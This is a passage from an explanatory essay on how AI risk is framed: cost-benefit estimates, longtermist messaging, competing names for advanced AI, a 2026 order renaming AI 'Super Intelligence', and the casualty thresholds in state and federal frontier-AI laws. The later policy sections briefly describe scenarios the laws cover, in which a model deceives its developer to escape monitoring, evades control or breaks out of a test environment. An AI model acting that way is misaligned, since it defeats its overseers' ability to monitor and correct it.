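Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000.

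How much of that to spend depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and half of it can be removed. Spending a full year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. By his rough approximation, the first dollar spent yields about $3 in benefits. Later dollars yield less, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income every year.

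With a risk of 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of national income. With a risk of 0.1%, the first dollar spent brings about 30 cents of benefit, so the best level is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from zero to 2% along with the other assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the best level in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

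### Where the two justifications diverge

Shulman and Thornley argued that longtermism "overshoots" as a basis for government policy, though they did not reject it as a personal philosophy. They said it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, and would then be voted out. They expected ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much, since it would justify funding most of the best measures.

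The priorities would still differ in places. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore more urgent for someone who counts present lives than for a longtermist. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation matter more to a longtermist, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggested that longtermists persuade people to value such refuges for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

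The two justifications differ most on how fast to build AI. A longtermist loses almost nothing from delay, but people alive today will die of old age while they wait for the medicine that advanced AI might bring. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people has to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe. Jones reported a related result from his earlier work, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates.

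In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that people who learned about AI's importance without caring about the far future might decide that the benefits to themselves outweighed a small risk, and push to build AI faster. They might also lose interest if progress slowed, or overlook the possibility that people solve alignment and then use AI to lock in bad values forever. He compared this with campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health, only for those people to switch from beef to chicken, so more animals suffer. He preferred to promote the goal itself, though he wanted to try both messages and see which caught on.

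### Funders and career advisers

The grant-makers moved toward Alexander's position. Open Philanthropy changed the heading for its AI and pandemic grants from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists an $88,240 grant from April 2024 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The grant paid for experiments on how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism, so Open Philanthropy evidently thought the wording mattered. In 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name that refers to neither the far future nor catastrophe.

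80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on AGI (human-level AI). That focus is on a technology, so a reader can accept it for the sake of either present or future people.

Forecasts of AI within a lifetime came before these changes. Cotra produced hers in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, and Alexander used it in 2022 as his main reason for new wording. This order suggests that people dropped the far future from their introductions partly because they had come to expect the danger within their own lives.

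The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is another possible reason, besides shorter forecasts. The fund had advertised its support for projects "to improve humanity’s long-term prospects", so its failure gave other donors grounds to avoid similar language. Funding was also not closely tied to the labels. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety had already grown many times over by 2021, when longtermist language was still spreading, so the later heading can't explain that growth.

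### Tests of the wording

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited early tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". He took this as a sign that longtermist messages might be at least as popular as talk of extinction. Results from later tests were less favorable for the word "longtermism".

Rethink Priorities (2024), in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which rated terms alone, descriptions alone, or terms with descriptions. Longtermism did poorly in all three, while global catastrophic risk reduction was fairly popular. In a separate survey, about 1,200 British adults rated terms with descriptions on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. An estimated 78% of people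 would rate AI safety above longtermism.

A score of 4.75 is still slightly favourable, and the terms were presented with different descriptions. The American description of global catastrophic risk reduction mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, while the one for longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away". People may have preferred a concrete danger to an abstract principle. Rethink Priorities called the studies pilots and warned against relying on them too much. It also found that intuition was a poor guide, since online prediction markets got four of six selected results wrong.

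Opinions about future people also depend on how the question is asked. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports two samples in which 47% to 61% of respondents gave priority to helping people now, while 18% to 34% preferred to treat future people as equals. But Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that asked whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. 23% said it was. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

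Alexander's alternative, "You and everyone you know", brings the danger closer in time but is still a message about extinction, so it may not be the most effective message either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and so tend not to engage with warnings of extinction. Their message tests with 1,063 respondents supported the view that concern rises when communicators talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

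### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint in AI ethics that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

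In every condition, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that fear of one danger crowds out fear of another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's account of the research that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

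Her caution is justified because survey participants don't have to choose between the two dangers. They can give both the highest rating, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one cannot spend it on the other, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage. To test whether extinction talk diverts money, researchers would have to follow the budgets of funders who could plausibly have supported either kind of work. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its focus on bias when it narrowed its remit, but its minister cited security and the existence of other programmes, so the case does not show that fear of extinction was responsible.

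Surveys of the public are also weak evidence about the donors who have paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy could fund AI safety whether or not most people liked longtermism. Presidents have required cost-benefit analysis for major regulations since the 1980s, so government agencies can apply it to a danger that voters seldom think about.

Public concern also does not guarantee money from a legislature. Pandemic preparedness was among the most popular causes in Rethink Priorities' British survey, and Covid-19 has killed more than 1.2 million Americans. President Joe Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion to prevent future pandemics. As Shulman and Thornley point out, Congress dropped that money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, while the pandemic continued.

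## Superintelligence, AGI, transformative AI or powerful AI: naming the technology

Alexander's case for talking about "you and everyone you know" rested on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. If she had forecast superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, she would have been answering a different question and might well have reached different dates. These terms and the newer "powerful AI" overlap in meaning, but each implies its own test of whether the technology has arrived.

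### Where the four terms came from

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom was already using the word "superintelligence" in a 1998 essay. To qualify, a system had to surpass people in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but it could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. He excluded the scientific community, which achieves things no individual could, because it does many things worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with it.

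The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and the danger of new arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term didn't catch on until Ben Goertzel, who was co-editing a book on the subject in about 2002, asked friends for a title. His working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The word "general" distinguished the goal from programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, but left open how general a system has to be.

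Holden Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in 2016 to explain why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. He defined it by its effect on society, reasoning that this is what a grant-maker cares about and that a system might have an enormous effect while lacking many human abilities. He also listed more specific conditions, any of which would be enough for AI to count as transformative. One was AI that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

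Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose "powerful AI" for his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought "AGI" was imprecise and carried "sci-fi baggage and hype". He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though that phrase arguably also evokes science fiction.

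### One system, four answers

The tests can classify the same system very differently. A hypothetical system might do most of the work of research scientists, from choosing experiments to writing up results, better than nearly all of them, but often fail to count the chairs in a photograph or say which of two lines is longer.

| Term | Test | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Does it greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field? | No. A child beats it at simple visual tasks, and it may be ordinary outside research |
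| AGI | Does it match people across most intellectual tasks? | Disputed. The answer depends on how much weight visual tasks get |
| Transformative AI | Does it change society as much as the industrial revolution did? | Not yet, but it may if its discoveries spread through the economy |
| Powerful AI | Does it outdo top experts in most relevant fields and work alone for weeks? | Probably, unless poor vision stops it from using a computer screen |

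This system could help build a superintelligence without being one, because Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines, and AI research is a form of research. Someone waiting for superintelligence would still see little cause for alarm in it. The term "transformative AI" has a different weakness as a warning, because nobody can be sure of an economic transformation until it is well under way.

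### AGI as a mission and a contract term

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition suited a company that had to raise money, because it described a product that would be very valuable. It also did not tie the mission to any particular method or date.

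The term "AGI" took on a legal function when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had achieved it. The arrangement was meant to keep the most consequential technology under the nonprofit's control. It also gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, since an early declaration would free OpenAI from its obligations and end Microsoft's access.

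In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. The hypothetical research system might pass this financial test despite doing poorly on visual tasks, while a more capable system might fail it if competition kept prices low.

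Under a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without an independent panel of experts verifying the claim. A declaration would also matter much less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Some other terms still depended on the panel, including the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an interviewer that AGI was "not a super useful term". The clause is the clearest case in which a name for the technology affected who could use it and who got paid, and it had that effect because the two companies wrote the name into a contract.

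### Transformative AI in forecasts and grants

Karnofsky's definition gave forecasters a question that grant-makers wanted answered. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which he considered high enough to make its risks a priority. Cotra's 2020 report then used comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, and when someone could afford it.

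Other work for Open Philanthropy treated the question as one of economic growth. In 2021, Tom Davidson examined whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, a rate that would double it in under three years. At the usual rate of about 3%, doubling takes roughly 23 years. Economists can model this growth without defining intelligence. In 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that had no part in founding AI safety, held a workshop on the economics of transformative AI.

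That is reasonable evidence that defining AI by its effects made the subject easier for economists to study, but weaker evidence that it affected funding. Karnofsky introduced the term while explaining a priority that Open Philanthropy had already chosen, so the term reflected the decision more than it caused it. Open Philanthropy also didn't use the term consistently. In 2023, when it offered prizes for essays that might change its views, it asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043.

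"Powerful AI" has been used more narrowly and remains closely tied to Amodei and his company, Anthropic. Anthropic used the term in March 2025 when it told the US government that it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. A detailed description of the technology helps a company make a prediction that others can check.

### Superintelligence as something to prohibit

Until 2024, most people who used the word "superintelligence" feared the technology. Then companies began to name it as their goal. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence that year after leaving OpenAI, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Campaigners could then oppose a goal that the companies had stated themselves.

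On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. In one sentence, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A short preamble says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to human extinction.

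More than 800 people had signed by the launch, and more than 100,000 by the end of the year. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

The signatories did not have to agree about existing AI. Hinton thought current systems were advancing alarmingly fast. Another signatory, the economist Daron Acemoglu, had estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and someone who thinks companies should not be pursuing it at all can both support prohibiting it, and the prohibition would not affect existing chatbots. The institute's 2023 open letter required more agreement about existing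 AI, because it called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released two weeks earlier.

The wording probably made this coalition easier to assemble, but the 2023 letter also attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and by 2025 far more people had used AI and formed a view of it. A regulator would have to recognise a superintelligence before it was finished. The statement left open how to do this, which is the hardest question, because its preamble describes only the finished system.

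In September 2026 two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a legal definition of superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 23 September 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also prohibit any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act's first test is much lower than Bostrom's and closer to common definitions of AGI. The invented research system might well meet it, since a broad range of tasks need not include vision.

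### The naming order of September 2026

That same month, President Donald Trump began using the word for AI in general. *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him telling the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake: "It's not fake. It's actually amazing." Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

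Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed an order on the new name, the same day that he and six companies signed the White House Accord. The White House made the order public in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which logs the change's progress, quotes the order's central instruction. The executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, and "will not acknowledge the usage" of those terms "in any applicable setting".

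The instruction covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the stated reason for the change, which is that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. John McCarthy, who named the field "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, later wrote that he chose the term partly to avoid association with cybernetics and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener.

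The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This covers both the invented research system and a spam filter, whereas Bostrom used the word for a machine beyond the best human minds.

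### Sixty days to write a definition

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one, so there is no public sign that Kratsios met the deadline. He may have met it privately, since the order required him to send the proposal to the president but did not require him to publish it.

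His draft could matter more than the renaming, since Wiley's lawyers expect it to affect the laws behind federal AI research and NIST's work on standards. Limiting the definition to the most capable systems would bring the official term closer to its older meaning but exclude some of what the government now calls SI. If the definition stays as broad as it is now, the law would have a new name for the same technology while most states, companies and foreign governments kept the old one.

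### How agencies complied

The order set no date for agencies to switch, and they moved at different speeds. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the new term immediately and even applied it to the previous administration's "SI policies". But when Inside the Suits checked on 2 October, the slogan on the White House home page was still "Lead the World in AI", and the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the slogan was "Lead the World in SI", and AI.gov had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI", though the White House menu still had one link to "AI.Gov".

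Some agency heads pushed hard. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and meeting recordings to show that senior NASA officials were speeding up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, which worried some employees. Four days later, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported a cable that extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but exempted legal language and historical records. NIST said only that it was working to update its communications.

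In early December Giella found that officials were mostly complying with the order but still mixing the two vocabularies. The State Department described Pax Silica, its programme to secure the supply chain for AI, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Some of this mixing is hard to avoid, because a project's name may be part of a grant that the order leaves unchanged.

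Outside the executive branch, the order has little force. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Elon Musk voluntarily wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" on X. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". He had already largely banned it from relevant documents when he promised in late October to ban it from all of them.

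The new term has changed the government's paperwork more than its programmes.

### Does the order weaken campaigns against superintelligence?

The administration's use of "super intelligence" for existing AI could make a limited demand sound extreme. Because "superintelligence" meant something that did not exist yet, the 2025 statement appealed to people who liked existing AI. Someone who has picked up the official usage may hear "ban superintelligence" as a call to ban the software on their phone. Campaigners write the term as one word and the administration writes it as two, but the two sound the same.

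The order also gives the word a favourable meaning. Trump wrote on 6 November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", which the signatories of the 2025 statement would have read as support for what they wanted to prohibit. Federal officials who want to discuss machines beyond human ability now need another term, because "superintelligence" covers less capable systems too.

The legal effect should be small, because a bill can define its own terms. Sanders and Casar defined "artificial superintelligence" by what a system can do, and a court would apply that definition whatever agencies put on their websites. The order also doesn't bind Congress. Representative Ted Lieu of California said in December that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or close to superintelligence. That would keep the older meaning in use in Washington.

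Campaigners have not given up the word either. In the same week as Lieu's remark, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a ban on superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also used the older sense when he warned that people would struggle to control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Trump praised the new name that week, but even he said AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". An official name that implies superhuman ability may make some people more nervous about the technology.

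Two months of continued use by politicians and executives is little evidence of what voters understand the term to mean. A survey could test that by asking one group whether the government should prohibit "superintelligence" and another whether it should prohibit AI that far exceeds human abilities. If support for prohibition fell after the order in the first group but held steady in the second, the new meaning would be the likely reason.

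## Existential, catastrophic, severe or systemic: the size of harm in policy texts

The ban Sanders and Casar proposed is unusual because it names the disempowerment of humanity as a harm to prevent. Most laws on advanced AI address smaller disasters, and several set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no cause, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. That November, the governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without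 mentioning extinction or defining "catastrophic".

### From extinction to a count

The Center for AI Safety's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from certain cyberattacks and crimes. It also included damage of at least $500 million from those cyberattacks and crimes, and other harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

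A year later Newsom signed a successor, *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

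The threshold in SB 53 changed during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 still gave it as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. The findings at the start of the bill give no reason for either figure.

New York took its harm threshold from California. The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced it with California's text. She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a mixture of the two texts. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word.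 Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill kept the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

### Why legislators avoided "existential"

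The drafting history shows the change more clearly than the reasons for it. One likely reason is that "existential" means different things to different people, so a prosecutor could not easily enforce a duty that depended on the word. At a Senate hearing two weeks before the extinction statement, Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and supposed that Altman had been thinking of the effect on jobs.

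Blumenthal later wrote a bill with Josh Hawley, a Republican, that listed kinds of harm instead of counting casualties. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the list ran from weaponization by foreign adversaries to "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomed that the resulting recommendations to Congress could include evaluations for existential risk. Officials can study a danger that nobody has measured much more easily than they can fine a company for creating it.

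Sponsors of the later bills talked about clear rules. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" and Americans protection from catastrophic risk. Hochul had similarly complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That bill already included a count, so a number alone did not satisfy her.

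Politicians who avoid the word "existential" in legislation may still use it to argue for a bill. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. He later introduced a bill to license advanced models.

OpenAI made a comparable change to its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, covered "catastrophic risk", which OpenAI defined as including existential risk. The April 2025 version instead uses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

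| Text | Harm | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no casualty count | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
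| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI | Put safeguards in place before releasing highly capable models | April 2025 version; voluntary |

Under the three laws, a developer's duties depend on the model's capabilities or computing power and the company's revenue, so they apply even if no one has died. The definition of harm determines which dangers the developer has to look for. BillTrack50 lists New York's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

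### Sixty deaths and $700 million

Suppose attackers use a frontier model to kill 60 people and cause $700 million in property damage. In one version, the model gives them expert-level help in making a nerve agent. In the other, they direct the model step by step as it shuts down a power grid, and patients die when hospitals lose electricity.

| Text | Nerve agent | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement | No | No |
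| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, though "mass casualties" had no definition | Yes, because the damage is above $500 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, because 60 is more than 50 | No, because people directed the model |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes, if the model's help was not publicly available | Yes, if the model gave help with a "cyber weapon" that was not publicly available |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the model's capabilities and how far the harm could spread | Same |
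| OpenAI's framework | No | No |

Both versions involve the same number of deaths, but California's law covers only the one with the nerve agent. Its clause on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its clause on weapons leaves out cyber weapons, which the FRONTIER Act added.

Causation could also decide the nerve agent case. SB 53 excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If the attackers' recipe was in a library book, the developer could argue that the law does not apply. A prosecutor could answer that the model did more than repeat the book, such as by correcting the attackers' mistakes, but would need records of the model's responses.

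The threshold matters too. Sixty deaths would have been too few to meet it under the July 2025 draft of SB 53 or the original RAISE Act. OpenAI's threshold is far higher still, since $700 million is less than 1% of even $100 billion.

European law uses different criteria, and a single death can make an event a "serious incident" that the developer has to report. Whether the attack reveals a systemic risk depends on whether it came from capabilities found only in the most advanced models and whether the harm could spread widely. An attack that anyone with access to the model could repeat would be more likely to qualify than one that relied on rare equipment.

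### What a count makes possible

Defining harm with a number gives a regulator something to enforce. A developer that says its model poses no catastrophic risk makes a claim about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of life, and both states prohibit materially false or misleading claims of this kind. By contrast, a company accused of misstating the risk of extinction could reply that nobody knows what that risk is.

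It also lets people who already deal with disasters use their own methods. An insurer can estimate how often losses will exceed $1 billion and charge for covering them. A 0.1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million a year. Insurance against extinction would make no sense, because nobody would be left to claim. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

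*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes what emergency planners could contribute. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so countries understand a report the same way. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report disease outbreaks. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies.

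Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. The comparison only partly supports agreed thresholds, because a legislature's choice of the number 50 does not determine when a model becomes dangerous.

It is less clear that countable harm won over sceptics. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, but both bills defined harm in countable terms, and SB 53 required much less of developers. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual outside audits. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required audits from 2030, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

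Better evidence comes from a dispute over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed a draft federal bill because it would have overridden too many state laws. Capitol Releases reports that Obernolte and Trahan then limited preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. Public Knowledge endorsed the new version because its narrow definition of catastrophe left states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

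The word "existential" does not always drive allies away. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter was probably easier to sign because its requests, such as binding standards and independent audits, would make sense without the claim about existential risk.

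### What falls outside the count

The requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up. If ten groups each used the same model to kill six people, 60 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. Software that took $200 from each of 10 million people would cause $2 billion in losses, but its developer could argue that these were 10 million separate thefts. The June 2026 federal draft avoided this problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition did not specify a single incident. The FRONTIER Act restored the requirement a month later.

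Policy texts that measure harm by deaths or property damage also leave out harm that is hard to count. Mengesha's example is psychological damage that emerges slowly among vulnerable people who use a model for a long time. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear might involve no deaths or property damage.

Warning signs can also fall below the threshold. The New York State Senate's original bill defined a safety incident by whether it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, a loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts without an injury if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In either state, a developer might therefore not have to report that a model broke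 out of a test environment and entered another company's computers.

The FRONTIER Act removed the requirement that theft and loss of control cause injury. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* counts three of the bill's four kinds of incident as requiring no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that escapes its test environment. The bill partly addressed the problem by separating the incidents the government should be told about from those that count as catastrophes.

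A numerical threshold also puts extinction in the same class as much smaller disasters. SB 53 applies the same definition to an attack that could kill 51 people and one that could kill everyone. In practice this may not leave out much, since a developer looking for ways its model could help kill 51 people with a virus will also find some of the ways it could help kill billions. But the law does not require the developer to spend more effort on the larger danger. Its 15-day reporting duty would be useless after an extinction, and a fine of $1 million or $3 million would not deter someone willing to risk causing an extinction.

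The FRONTIER Act took the size of a harm into account by weighing risks against benefits. Under its July text, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people and a 1% chance of killing 800,000 both come to 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths would treat them alike, but people could recover from the second disaster and change the law.

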